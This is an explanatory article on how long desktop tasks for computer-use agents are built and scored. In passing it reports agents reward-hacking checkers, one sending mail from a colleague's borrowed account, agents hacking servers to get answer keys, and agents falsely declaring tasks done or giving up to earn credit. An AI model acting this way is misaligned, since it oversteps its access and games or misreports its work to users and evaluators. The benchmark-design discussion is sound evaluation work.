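# Evaluating computer-use agents on long desktop tasks

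## What computer-use agents do and what a benchmark has to decide

A computer-use agent consists of an AI model and the software that runs it. It carries out an instruction by operating a computer through the same interface a person uses, receiving screenshots and responding with mouse clicks, keystrokes and scrolling. It needs no special connection to the programs it operates, so in principle it can work in any program with a window, from a spreadsheet to an old insurance portal. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer models that work this way, and developers build their own agents around them.

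A benchmark for these agents is a set of tasks plus a rule for deciding which runs succeeded. The rule is fairly easy to write when the task is to delete one website's cookies. Tasks in recent benchmarks are much more demanding. In one task from *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark by the XLANG Lab and collaborators, the agent must file an expense claim. This involves following a written guide, finding the correct amount among messy receipts, tracing orders through an inbox and a bank account, recovering employee details from an earlier report, and reacting to a new email that arrives partway through. Such a run can take hundreds of actions, and there are many ways it can come close to succeeding but still fail.

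### One run from start to finish

In a much smaller, invented example, a user types, "Sort the orders in orders.ods by date, oldest first, and email the file to Dana." The instruction goes to the *harness*, the software around the model that supplies screenshots, defines the allowed actions and executes them. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* compares the harness to "the hands on the keyboard and mouse".

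The model has no picture of the screen yet, so its first response often just requests a screenshot. The harness captures one and sends it. The model writes some reasoning (the file is on the desktop, so open it) and returns an action, a double-click at specific pixel coordinates. The harness performs the double-click, captures the screen again and sends the new picture, which shows the open spreadsheet. The model then opens the sort menu, picks the date column, saves, switches to the mail program, types Dana's address, attaches the file and clicks Send, with fresh screenshots and more reasoning along the way. Finally, it returns a message for the user, "I sorted the orders and emailed them to Dana", and requests no further action, which the harness treats as the end of the run.

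Some harnesses send the *accessibility tree* as well as a picture. The tree is a structured text description of what is on the screen (buttons, menus, text fields), which operating systems maintain mainly for screen readers. *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the desktop benchmark on which much later work builds, gave agents the screenshot, the tree or both, and found that the tree could help or mislead them, depending on the model. The agents in *OSWORLD 2.0* work from screenshots.

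Xie and colleagues model this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. The computer is in some state *s*, and the agent receives an observation *o* and returns an action *a*. A transition function maps *s* and *a* to the next state, and a reward function scores the run between 0 and 1. Partial observability matters most for evaluation, because a screenshot shows a few windows but may not show whether the file on disk matches the one in the window, or whether the email has left the outbox.

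The full record of a run is its *trajectory*. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a sequence (*s*₀, *a*₁, *s*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ, *s*ₙ) of screenshots and actions, and most recordings also keep the model's written reasoning. Here *s* stands for a screenshot, whereas Xie and colleagues used it for the state of the machine. The difference matters because a program that inspects the computer after a run has different evidence from a judge who reads the trajectory.

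Nothing in the loop checks the agent's final announcement. In Xie and colleagues' benchmark, the agent ends a run with the action DONE, or with FAIL if it judges the task impossible. FAIL earns credit when the task is impossible. In the Anthropic and OpenAI tools, a run ends when a response contains no action. A run also ends if the agent runs out of steps. Anthropic's documentation for Claude, *Computer use tool*, warns that the model sometimes acts as if an action had succeeded without checking the result. It suggests having Claude state after each step what the screenshot shows and whether the step worked.

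*ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that strings short tasks together, reports a more obvious form of the problem. When agents received the tasks one at a time, 15% of the sampled failures were runs in which the agent took at most one action on a later task and then declared itself done.

### Steps, turns and tool calls

A *step* is one round of the loop, in which the agent observes the screen and acts. A *tool call* is a single request to the harness, such as clicking, typing some text or taking a screenshot. When a harness allows one call per step, the two counts are equal. Current tools also let the model batch its calls, so one response can click the address field, type Dana's address and request a screenshot. The harness runs the calls in order. Under Anthropic's rules, it stops at the first failure and reports the rest as not executed.

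Batching several tool calls into one step changes an agent's step and tool-call counts a lot. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 190.5 steps per task with one call per step. With batching, it averaged 103 steps and 481.8 tool calls. The batched agent therefore did about half as much measured in steps, but about two and a half times as much measured in tool calls.

Batching calls can also leave a less complete record. In Anthropic's tool, only a screenshot or a zoom has to return an image. A click can return just "OK", which means the harness performed the click, but not that it hit anything useful. Someone reviewing a batch of five calls may have only one image to work from.

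The two papers define "turn" differently. *OSWORLD 2.0* uses it to mean a step. Siu and colleagues use it to mean one message from the user, and the agent may take up to 75 steps before the next message.

The word "agent" needs some care too. A published score belongs to the model and its harness working together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, and the same model in a different harness is in effect a different agent. (An *evaluation harness* is something else again: the infrastructure that sets up the tasks, runs the agents and collects the grades.)

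### What makes a task long

Researchers call the demanding tasks "long-horizon", and they measure the length in at least three ways.

Agent steps are the easiest to count, but the count depends on the agent as much as the task. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, with one call per step, averages on the same 108 tasks ranged from 173.5 steps for Qwen 3.7-Plus to 326.7 for MiniMax M3. A task can look short because the agent gave up early, or long because it kept repeating actions without making progress.

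Human time is a steadier measure because it does not change with each new model. The median task in *OSWORLD 2.0* takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes in the 2024 benchmark. But a task that is quick for a person can be hard for an agent. A person can easily close a pop-up that drifts across the screen, but an agent works from still images, and the pop-up may have moved by the time its click arrives.

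The third measure is how much the parts of a task depend on one another. Renaming fifty files by hand takes many steps and a fair amount of time, but renaming one file doesn't depend on renaming any other. In the expense claim, if the agent misreads an amount on a receipt, it enters the wrong amount in the form, and everything it later checks against the form is affected by the mistake.

Suppose an agent gets each of fifty parts of a task right 98% of the time. If the parts are independent, on average 98% of the work comes out right. If each part needs the one before it, the first mistake spoils everything after it, and the average share of correct work is (0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98⁵⁰)/50, or about 62%. The chance of a perfect run is the same in both cases, 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. A benchmark that counts only perfect runs would therefore give both tasks the same average score, while one that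 gives partial credit would score them 98% and 62%. This model is simplified, because real agents can go back and fix a mistake, and an agent that misreads the naming rule will get all fifty files wrong at once.

A run can also continue after a mistake in a step that later steps depend on. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) paired a 115-step recording of a person designing a logo with an instruction that called for a triangle, but the logo in the recording has a pentagon. The recolouring and export then go exactly as requested, and the finished image looks complete unless someone checks the shape.

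Benchmark builders disagree about how much the parts of a long task should depend on one another. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept only tasks whose *subgoals*, or intermediate results, must be reached in order. These tasks average 9.2 subgoals each. They left out tasks such as opening a video and then opening an unrelated text document. They also fault ChainWorld, by Siu and colleagues, for joining tasks that have little to do with each other. The criticism seems mostly fair. Siu and colleagues did consider files that one task produces and another uses, but they were mainly concerned with preventing earlier tasks from disrupting later ones, and every task kept its own instruction and its own check. Their chains do test whether an agent can keep track of several jobs without neglecting any, which is also part of office work.

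### Three questions about a finished run

An evaluator can judge the *outcome* (whether the result is right) and the *process* (whether the agent reached it acceptably and whether each step was sound). In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may report that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

Four possible runs of the spreadsheet job show how the answers come apart.

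| What happens | Right result? | Acceptable route? | Sound steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Undone sort.** The agent sorts by customer name, undoes it, sorts by date and sends the file. | Yes | Yes | No: it wasted two |
| **Borrowed account.** The mail program asks for a password, so the agent sends the sorted file from a colleague's open webmail. | Yes | No | Yes, if "sound" means that each click worked and moved the job along |
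| **Stuck email.** The agent does everything correctly, but the mail server is down, and it tells the user so. | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Scrambled sheet.** The agent sorts the date column alone, so dates now sit beside the wrong orders, and sends the file. | No | Yes | One bad step, then good ones |

The scrambled sheet is the hardest of these for an evaluator to detect, because the screen shows a tidy column of dates. A benchmark may use a *checker*, a program that inspects files and application data after the run. If the checker tests only that the dates ascend and that Dana has the file, the run passes. To catch the error, it has to compare whole rows, which someone must anticipate when writing it.

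A message sent from the borrowed account passes any check that looks in Dana's inbox but ignores the sender. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), which covers AI agents more generally, calls a goal reached by an unsound procedure a "corrupt success". Wang and colleagues expect stronger agents to be more capable of this, and they point to an OpenAI security incident in which agents hacked third-party servers to get the answer keys for a test.

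In the case of the stuck email, by contrast, the agent did nothing wrong, but Dana still has no file. For this reason, Rosset and colleagues, who work on web tasks, mark every run separately on outcome and process. The outcome mark is yes or no, depending on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process mark is based on a list of criteria, each worth some points, and is the share of available points earned on the criteria that applied. An agent that finds the right product and then hits a login wall can score full marks on process and fail on outcome.

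Researchers draw the lines between these categories in different places. Suppose the agent sends Dana the correct file but also copies in the whole sales team. Rosset and colleagues would almost always count this unrequested side effect as a failed outcome, but deduct only part of the process score. Lù and colleagues also mark such a run as a failure, even though the agent has completed the intended goal under their definition of a "Bad Side Effect". A checker that tests only whether Dana received the file would pass the run. Two success rates may therefore differ simply because side effects count as failures in only one of them.

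Somebody has to write down a rule for which routes are acceptable. OpenAI advises developers to have the agent ask the user immediately before it sends anything on the user's behalf, and does not list sending among the actions that the original instruction can approve in advance. By that standard, even an agent that undoes its sort makes a mistake if it clicks Send without asking. Many people who had just typed "email the file to Dana" would find the question annoying, and in a benchmark with no user to answer it, the agent would be stuck.

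Whether each step is sound is also hard to judge. Wang and colleagues had people mark which subgoal each step aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step made progress on it or completed it. People could reasonably disagree about whether a step makes progress if it adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug. None of these marks records whether the agent was entitled to take the step, so the run that used the borrowed account can score well on each step.

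People agree less about process than about outcome, at least when they judge a run as a whole. Rosset and colleagues had two annotators judge the same runs independently. The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's κ (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.57 for outcome and 0.45 for process.

Researchers have several kinds of evidence for answering these questions. Checkers inspect the final state of the computer, and audits review the verdicts for errors. Controlled comparisons change only one thing, such as the number of steps allowed. AI models called model judges use screenshots or files to decide whether a run succeeded. People label single steps, and models write short comments, called reflections, on what the last action did and whether it was right. Researchers can also read whole recordings to see how an agent did the work.

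## How long desktop tasks are built and checked before release

Someone has to write each task, prepare the computer it starts on and decide what counts as success before anyone can judge a run. Xie and colleagues developed the usual method in 2024. They collected 369 tasks for Ubuntu, a version of Linux, from forums, tutorials, guidelines and one another, and nine of the researchers prepared a starting state and a checking script for each task. The tasks run in a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one. An agent can damage a virtual machine without harming anything else, and the harness can save the machine's whole state as a *snapshot* and restore it for the next agent.

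People often want help halfway through a job, so many of the tasks begin there, with files in place, programs open and windows arranged. For each task, a short configuration file lists what to download, open and resize after a shared snapshot has loaded. This avoids storing a separate snapshot for every task, which would have taken up gigabytes each time.

In 2024 people completed about 72% of these tasks, and the best agent completed 12%. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on a later edition by mid-2026. The tasks were short and rarely involved more than one or two programs. Some depended on live websites. To score a task about a researcher's citation count, for example, the checker had to look up the current number. When Siu and colleagues reused the tasks, they left out eight that need Google Drive.

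### Where the 108 tasks came from

The XLANG Lab set two conditions for tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0*. Each task had to be difficult because its parts depended on one another, not because it was repetitive or combined unrelated jobs. The information needed for the task also had to be where it would be in real life, scattered across files, messages and old records, with only some of it in the instruction.

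Long desktop tasks are hard to find. Companies rarely publish their complete workflows, which involve private data and in-house tools, so public material consists mostly of beginners' tutorials and complaints about single problems. The lab tried four ways of getting tasks, and about 90% of the final tasks came from one of them, a small group of annotators it had trained itself. An annotator learned a field by watching YouTube tutorials, reading the documentation and trying out the software, then drafted a task based on Reddit discussions, tutorials or their own work. A second annotator reviewed the draft for feasibility, ambiguity and overlap with other tasks. The person who proposed a task also built its files, set up its environment and wrote its scoring code.

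Interviews with practitioners produced good candidate tasks, but each one took a lot of work. Questionnaires were quick to send out but yielded few usable tasks. Respondents were asked to describe a task, supply the input files and specify the finished product. They had trouble judging how complex the task should be, and they rarely answered the follow-up questions that would have filled in missing context.

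Proposals written by a language model came in fastest, but their input files were unrealistic and their workflows tended to string together unrelated operations. The proposals also didn't account for other valid ways of doing a task, which left openings for *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns credit without doing the work. The lab kept using these proposals, but only for ideas.

This affects what "professional" means in the benchmark's results. The practitioners only described their work, and the lab did not ask them to solve the tasks or review the scoring. The scoring therefore reflects what a capable outsider who has studied the software would consider a good result, and an accountant or a radiologist might set a different standard. The choice of subjects also reflects who wrote the tasks. Research, education and creative production account for over 40% of the tasks. Nine of the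 23 websites the lab built for individual workflows concern student or university business, including a university reimbursement portal and a request form for the DS-2019, a US visa document.

### Websites, records and a simulated user

The lab built its own versions of email, banking, team chat and other sites to avoid depending on live services. A live site can change its layout or block automated visitors, and nobody can reset its history between runs. The paper reports 31 of these self-hosted sites, but its appendix lists 48.

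Each site keeps its contents in a structured text file. Before a run, the setup program writes the starting contents, for example an inbox with 40 specific emails. The agent then uses the site through a browser, and afterwards the checker reads the contents and any files the agent uploaded. A browser cookie identifies each run, so several agents can use the same site at once without seeing one another's changes. The lab also renamed most of the sites, for example Gmail to MailHub and Slack to TeamChat, partly because an agent that closed a tab might otherwise open the real Gmail.

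Annotators filled the sites and the desktop with one user's records, keeping names, dates, amounts, earlier submissions and message histories consistent across all of them. This is laborious, but a long task is not much use without it, and a deliberate conflict can test an agent only if there are no accidental ones. If an annotator mistyped a number and a receipt no longer matched a bank statement, a careful agent would stop and ask, and the checker might then mark it down for not finishing.

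Some tasks contain deliberate gaps. In the DS-2019 task, the financial certificate on file shows $12,000, but the programme costs $18,000. The agent should notice the shortfall and ask for a new certificate before it submits anything. An AI model plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts about the task. Without this limit, an agent could hand the whole problem to the user. The replacement certificate in the DS-2019 task has suspicious metadata, which the agent should also question.

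The lab tested four models for the role by having people check whether their answers were reasonable. It chose Claude Sonnet 4.6, which passed every time. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.83%. The test may have been smaller than the paper's description of 20 tasks with 20 situations each, which would make 400 answers. No whole number of reasonable answers out of 400 gives 95.83%, but 115 out of 120 does. Six tasks with 20 situations each would make 120 answers, and only six tasks in the benchmark carry the label for asking the user.

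The environment can also change during a run. In a purchase-order task, a manager has posted budget rules and vendor restrictions in the team chat. While the agent is working, a new message makes an exception for one item, and a later message raises the hardware budget and changes the approved vendor. Nothing forces the agent to check the chat again, and if it doesn't, it will fill in the form incorrectly even if every click is accurate.

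### Ten kinds of difficulty

The lab tagged each task with the kinds of difficulty it contains. A task can have several tags, so the tag counts add up to far more than the 108 tasks.

| Tag | Tasks | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-source reasoning | 46 | Combine facts from separate places, such as a bank charge, a receipt and a policy |
| Visual-spatial precision | 45 | Place, align or time something exactly |
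| Implicit-state inference | 43 | Work out where an unstated fact must be, such as an employee number in an old form |
| Multi-item state tracking | 43 | Keep many rows, records or events correct at once, exceptions included |
| Conflict disambiguation | 39 | Decide which of several contradictory sources to follow |
| Multimodal editing | 30 | Create, change or check images, video, audio or 3D models |
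| Tutorial following | 22 | Take a procedure from a guide, a video or earlier finished work |
| Dynamic environment | 10 | Change plans when new information arrives mid-task |
| Streaming interaction | 6 | Act on a screen that changes between the screenshot and the click |
| Proactive interaction | 6 | Notice that something is missing or wrong, and ask the user |

Several long desktop tasks are difficult for reasons that have little to do with operating software. One editing task requires the agent to find every spider in a clip from the video game *Hogwarts Legacy* and black it out without changing the clip's length or frame rate. An agent that knows the video editor perfectly could still fail because it doesn't recognise the spiders.

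Scores for the tags at the bottom of the table are fragile because each tag covers so few tasks. With six tasks, one extra success raises the completion rate by 17 percentage points. The streaming tasks, such as the one with the drifting pop-up, include some that the lab describes as structurally impossible for agents that work from separate screenshots. Failure on those tasks reflects the harness more than the model's judgement, and this type of agent cannot score 100% on a benchmark that includes them.

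A tag identifies something a task contains, but the tag alone does not explain why an agent failed the task. For example, an agent may fail the purchase-order task before the first new message arrives, in which case the messages did not cause the failure.

### Looking for faults in both directions

Once a task was ready to run, a coding agent wrote *unit tests* for it, which are small programs that check that the scoring code gives the right score in a known situation. Two independent annotators then did the whole task. They checked that a person could solve it with the materials provided, and that the *checkpoints*, the conditions that each earn part of the score, covered the main work with sensible weights. Finally, several strong AI agents attempted the task, and the team read through the recordings. If any of these checks revealed a disagreement, the team revised the task or its scoring.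 It removed tasks that stayed ambiguous or infeasible.

These checks catch different faults. Unit tests can find scoring code that breaks, but they follow the same scoring plan as the code, so they are unlikely to reveal gaps in the plan. People doing the task will notice a missing file or an unclear instruction, but they will mostly do the work the way its author intended. Agents are more likely to try something odd, such as editing a project file directly, calling a website's programming interface or reading the browser's storage, and their runs show whether the scoring handles such approaches correctly.

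The team looked for two opposite errors. One, a *false positive*, is a verdict of success on a run that did not do what was asked. In the lab's example, an agent must find the shortest walking route. If the checker looks only at the points along the way, the agent can pass by submitting a driving route through the same points. To find such gaps, the team reviewed tasks by hand, read recordings and had coding agents write tests for ways to cheat the checker.

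A *false negative* occurs when the checker marks a run as failed even though it did what was asked, for instance by rejecting a harmless difference in formatting. Where the acceptable answers formed a limited set, the team loosened the check or gave a model judge a narrow question to answer. Otherwise, the team made the instruction stricter or dropped the task.

Fixing one kind of error in a check can introduce the other, so a task needs testing again after every repair. A looser check lets in more wrong results, and each condition added to keep out driving routes could also reject a good walking route.

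This process also affects which tasks end up in the benchmark. If developers can't say in advance what good results look like, they drop the task or write a more exact instruction than a real manager would. For example, they can't include "Make the slides look better" unless someone first defines "better."

The trial runs exposed only the shortcuts that those particular agents took, though they also showed the team valid solutions that the annotators had not expected. A later model that behaves differently may find other shortcuts, or have a valid but unusual solution marked wrong. The lab acknowledges that agents may learn over time to exploit quirks of the self-hosted sites.

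### What a release pins, and what it leaves open

Some faults remain in published benchmarks, and the builders keep fixing them. For example, if the lab repairs a broken button on the insurance site in August, an agent tested in September faces an easier benchmark than one tested in July, even though both results are reported under the same benchmark name.

The lab therefore publishes numbered releases and advises comparing results only within the same release. Each release specifies the exact versions of the tasks, the website code, the OSWorld code and the Ubuntu system image for each hosting service. It also includes *hashes* of the tasks, short codes that change if anyone alters a file. The lab puts corrections in a new release and leaves the old one unchanged, and every run records the release it used. The results in *OSWORLD 2.0* come from v2026.06.24.

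Other groups can now run the same version, but two results from it may still differ for reasons other than the agent. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used the official June release with its tasks, sites and virtual machine, but changed the model that served as judge and simulated user. The lab had used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both roles, while *LongHorizon-Harness* used Qwen 3.7-Plus, the same model that was doing the tasks. Qwen was not among the four models that the lab had tested for either role. Model judging accounts for about 11.5% of the total score, so most of the scoring stays the same. But when a task depends on asking the user a question, a different model now answers. *LongHorizon-Harness* also let its agent run shell commands directly, outside the graphical interface.

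Agents in *OSWORLD 2.0* can still search and browse real websites, which no release can keep from changing, so they may find different content in December than in June. The lab has also published the tasks and its recordings of agents attempting them. This helps others check the results, but later models may have trained on the material.

### Length from repetition and from joined tasks

Wu, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Marathon*, get their length from the repetition that the XLANG Lab ruled out. The benchmark has 100 tasks in which an agent repeats a routine for each item in a pile, such as entering receipts, grading exam papers or turning annotated PDFs into notes. They write a task as

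M = {m_pre, m₁, m₂, …, m_N, m_post}

For an expense report, m_pre is filling in the employee's name and number, each of m₁ to m_N is entering one receipt, and m_post is completing the summary and submitting the form. Adding receipts makes the task longer without any new design work. At their current size, the tasks take a person roughly 50 to 200 steps.

The items are separate entries on one form. An amount in the wrong field can displace the next entry, and a single wrong amount makes the total wrong. The parts of the task therefore depend on one another more than in renaming fifty files, but less than in the XLANG Lab's expense claim, where a new email can change the plan.

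Wu and colleagues spent about three months preparing the documents. They took templates from public websites, replaced the names and account numbers with invented ones, and added photographed receipts with realistic lighting and angles from existing datasets. Three annotators cross-checked every annotation. Five other people then did each task from beginning to end under the same conditions as the agents.

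Those five got 88% of the individual fields right and 81% of the complete items, such as a whole receipt. Wu and colleagues rightly take this as evidence that people can understand and solve the tasks. These scores are also a more realistic target than 100%. But the average doesn't show how much of the remaining 19% of items is due to tired people making slips and how much is due to unclear tasks or faulty checks.

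A high score on *OS-Marathon* would mean that an agent can keep to a routine without drifting or stopping early, which is useful for jobs like processing 60 receipts. It would be weaker evidence of how well the agent handles work where each part is new, because an agent that has understood one receipt has understood most of the task.

Siu and colleagues built their 347 chains by joining two, three or four existing OSWorld tasks instead of writing new ones. Their program profiles each task, listing the snapshot it needs, the files it writes, the accounts it relies on and anything it destroys. It then scores how well each ordered pair of tasks fits together, since a task that wipes the browser's data can follow one that needs a saved login but cannot come before it. It rejects some pairs outright, for instance if they need different snapshots or if the first task shuts down a program without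 restoring it.

The program then searches for chains that follow these rules. Claude Opus 4.7 read each of the 389 candidates to decide whether the tasks could plausibly belong to one user's session, and rejected 9. A final check covers the computer's state across the whole chain. If a chain of four tasks fails, the program tries the first three alone.

Joining tasks into chains seems to work mechanically, since only 3% of a sample of 320 failed runs failed because of setup or runtime problems. The chains' resemblance to a real working day is much less certain. The evidence for it is an assessment by one model, which was also one of the four agents tested, and Siu and colleagues say that independent human ratings should come next.

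The selection also changes the mix of tasks. Only 189 of the 361 available tasks appear in any chain, and tasks that delete or overwrite things are somewhat more common among those left out. Leaving out more of these tasks is a reasonable way to keep the chains runnable, but it means the chains include less cleanup after destructive steps than real desktop work does.

A chain score alone doesn't show how well an agent handles several jobs at once. An agent that gets each short task right 80% of the time, independently of the others, will complete 64% of pairs and 41% of chains of four even if joining the tasks does no harm. Measuring any further drop in performance caused by joining them would require running the same agent on the same tasks separately. Siu and colleagues include GPT-5.5's published score on the original benchmark for context, but note that it does not come from the matching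 set of tasks.

One well-controlled comparison is between giving the agent all the instructions at once and giving them one at a time. The tasks and the total number of steps allowed are the same, but only the agent that gets everything at once can choose how to divide its steps among the tasks. The scoring also differs slightly. When the tasks arrive one at a time, the checker scores each one immediately, so an agent that ruins the first file while working on the third keeps its credit for the first.

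### Specialist software, interruptions and the command line

An agent can also struggle because it doesn't know the program. In *DeskCraft*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) wrote 538 tasks for 11 applications, including the video editor Kdenlive and the 3D program Blender as well as office software. They drew on 224 manuals and tutorials and made sure that no two tasks in the same application test the same basic feature. The checkers have to read each program's project files. The project page lists 98 checkers for Kdenlive, Blender and the sound editor Audacity, compared with six for the office programs.

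The 386 standard tasks are divided into three levels of roughly equal size. Level 1 tasks require one clearly specified operation, and level 2 tasks require two to four that depend on one another. Level 3 tasks come from real workflows and end in a finished product. Only level 3 tasks, with over 50 steps, count as long here, so the overall score mostly reflects performance on shorter tasks. The levels describe what a task demands, not how many steps an agent will take. GPT-5.4 averaged 25 steps even on level 1, and 71 on level 3.

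In the other 152 tasks, the user sends more messages as the work goes on. A script triggers each new message after a set number of steps, when the agent asks a question, or when the agent says it has finished. An AI model writes the messages, but the script fixes what the user wants next and moves on even if the agent has not completed the previous part. Every agent therefore gets the same changes of plan, which makes their scores comparable. However, the interruptions are not equally disruptive, because after 30 steps a quick agent may be almost done while a slow one has barely started.

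In the purchase-order task in *OSWORLD 2.0*, the agent has to decide on its own to check the chat, whereas the harness in *DeskCraft* delivers the message directly and, in the version for the Kimi agent, marks it as highest priority. A good score on *DeskCraft* would therefore show that the agent can change course when told to, but not whether it would have noticed the message by itself. Agents get even more help in the tasks that require them to ask a question, because the prompt tells them to ask if the instruction is ambiguous. GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6 still did worst on those tasks, usually guessing instead of asking.

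The quality control, as described, is lighter than the XLANG Lab's. Practitioners wrote a plan for checking each task, a language model turned it into code, and a person and a model reviewed the code. This review can catch code that doesn't follow the plan, but someone doing the task from start to finish is better able to discover that the plan itself was wrong.

All the benchmarks so far aim to test work in a graphical interface, but an agent with access to a terminal may hardly need one. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the original OSWorld tasks, an agent that used only the command line and never saw the screen was about as accurate as the same model with screenshots, and needed only half as many steps. A high score on OSWorld therefore does not necessarily mean that an agent is good at using windows and menus.

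They responded with 114 tasks meant to require both. In one, a monitoring dashboard shows a spike in server errors, and the agent has to edit a configuration file and then return to the dashboard to see whether the errors have stopped. Each task can be traced to a public source, such as a GitHub issue, a report on a past outage or a request from a user of the agent OpenClaw. A task is included only if the agent must switch between the two ways of working several times and use more than one application. In the best runs, the median task took 76 tool calls and 16 switches.

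To make the main rule checkable, Li and colleagues list 19 elementary operations that only one side can perform, such as capturing the record of a program crash, and note which of these each task needs. An expert supplies a reference run. An independent reviewer then checks the instruction, setup and admission rules, and three pilot agents try the task. The task may be revised if the agents fail, but their answers are never used as the correct ones.

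Li and colleagues also tested the rule by giving agents only the graphical interface or only the command line. No model passed more than 3.5% of the tasks under either restriction, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed 35.1% with both. This is good evidence that the agents needed both in practice, but it doesn't show that the tasks require both. The agents with only the graphical interface failed because their screenshots filled the model's *context window*, the amount of material it can take in at once, before the task was over, so a model with a larger window might do better. Li and colleagues also count bypassing the graphical interface from the command line as cheating, which may partly explain the low command-line score.

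An agent that passes *WeaveBench* can move between a dashboard and a configuration file without losing track of either, which is close to what a system administrator does. The admission rules exclude any task that a person could complete entirely in windows and menus, which rules out nearly everything many office workers do.

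## Judging success from the final state of the computer

A checker looks at what the agent left on the computer and usually ignores how it got there. Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Omni*, a benchmark of 300 tasks on desktops, phones and the web, write the rule as

R(τ) = g(s_T)

where τ is the trajectory, s_T is the state of the machine at the end and g is the checker for that task. Only the last state appears on the right-hand side, so two runs that leave the machine in the same state get the same score.

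### From a saved file to a score

The OSWorld documentation includes a task that starts with Chrome open on the blog post "LLM Powered Autonomous Agents" and requires the agent to save the page as a PDF. The task's configuration file names the functions that fetch the evidence, called *getters*, and the function that judges it, called the *evaluator*.

After the run, one getter looks for a file with an exact name at an exact place on the virtual machine's desktop and copies it out. Another getter makes a new PDF from the live web page to serve as the correct answer. The evaluator, `compare_pdfs`, compares the two files and returns a number. In Xie and colleagues' scheme, 1 means success, a decimal below 1 means partial success, and 0 means failure.

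A perfect PDF saved in the wrong folder fails because the getter checks only one place. That is fair only if the instruction named the folder. Generating the reference PDF from the live blog post at scoring time keeps it current if the blogger edits the post. But if the site is down, the checker has nothing to compare the agent's file with.

The evidence a checker needs varies by task. To see whether an agent has made VLC the default video player, a checker can read the system setting and look for "vlc.desktop". For the mail program Thunderbird, Xie and colleagues read the user's profile folder and decrypt the account details. For the code editor VS Code, they install their own extension to report internal settings. They wrote 134 evaluation functions in all, and writing and testing each task's evaluation took about two hours on average.

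*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead uses checkers written by AI agents, for 33 applications and 1,000 tasks. The researchers prefer application data to screenshots because many conditions for success never appear on the screen.

Benchmarks differ in how they treat an agent that doesn't save its work. In one OSWorld task about tab stops in a LibreOffice document, the harness brings the window to the front and presses Ctrl+S before the checker opens the file. Wei and colleagues' harness also attempts a final save when it matters. Shen and colleagues judge only what the machine has stored, since a document can look complete while the saved file is wrong. An agent that never saves can therefore pass one benchmark and fail another. The stricter rule seems closer to what a user needs, at least when the user has asked for a file.

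### When the right answer is to give up

Thirty of Xie and colleagues' 369 tasks are impossible. They come from real users' online requests for features that no longer exist or never did. The correct response is the action FAIL. A correct run may leave the computer unchanged, so the final state is little help, and the score depends on whether the agent declared FAIL.

The score doesn't depend on the agent's reasons, so an agent that establishes that the image editor GIMP lacks a feature gets the same credit as one that gives up because it can't find the menu.

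An agent that answered FAIL to every task without looking at the screen would score 8.1%, because 30 of the 369 tasks are impossible and FAIL is the correct answer to those. In 2024, Xie and colleagues tested 26 combinations of model and input, and 21 of them scored less than that. They noted that some agents, notably Gemini Pro working from screenshots alone, gave up easily and got undeserved credit. That agent's best category was professional software, where it scored 16.3%. In that category 15 of the 49 tasks are impossible, more than in any other, so giving up probably accounts for some of its score.

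Eight points matter less now that the best agents score above 80% on these tasks, but impossible tasks can still distort the results for a single program. *AnyAct* (2026), which reuses 198 of the tasks, has 26 for GIMP and includes the 10 impossible ones in the total, so an agent that always gave up would score 38% on that program. Reporting possible and impossible tasks separately would fix this. Xie and colleagues did so for one GPT-4V agent, which got 16.7% of the impossible tasks right and 13.3% of the possible ones.

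### Partial score and binary completion

A long task has too many requirements for a single comparison. Tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0* have 27.25 checkpoints on average. For a task with *n* checkpoints, let cᵢ be 1 if the final state meets checkpoint *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and let wᵢ be that checkpoint's weight. The weights sum to 1. Then

partial score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

binary completion = 1 if every cᵢ = 1, and 0 otherwise

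The benchmark reports the average partial score and the completion rate over all tasks. A task counts as complete only if its partial score is exactly 1.00. The research group Epoch AI charts the completion rate and includes the partial score in the downloadable data.

A checkpoint is a condition on the computer's final state, not a moment in the run. The checker tests all the checkpoints at the end and doesn't require the agent to meet them in a particular order, because there are usually several good ways to do the work. One agent may collect every receipt before opening the expense form, while another fills in the form as it finds each one. A required order would penalise one of them for no good reason. However, the score doesn't show when an agent went wrong, and it gives no credit for work that the agent finished and later overwrote.

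A published success rate on the older benchmark, OSWorld, may include some credit for unfinished tasks. *Work2Skill* (2026) points out that checkers in OSWorld-Verified, the revised edition, can return fractions, and that the official script averages these and calls the result the "success rate". *OSWORLD 2.0*, however, describes its predecessor's scoring as pass or fail.

Small lapses can produce a large gap between partial and binary scores. On a task with 27 equally weighted checkpoints, an agent that meets 26 has a partial score of 26/27, or about 0.96, and a binary score of 0. If an agent meets each checkpoint 98% of the time, independently of the others, its average partial score is 0.98, but it meets all 27 only 0.98²⁷ of the time, or about 58%. At 95% per checkpoint, it completes only about 25% of its tasks.

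The best result in the original paper was 20.6% binary completion and a 54.8% partial score, by Claude Opus 4.8 with batched tool calls. Independent failures at each checkpoint can't explain the gap between these scores. If failures were independent, an agent would have to meet each checkpoint about 94% of the time to complete 20.6% of tasks. An agent that met each checkpoint 54.8% of the time would complete about one task in 11 million. Checkpoints tend to pass or fail together because a misread policy can spoil several fields of a form at once, and some tasks are easier than others from start to finish.

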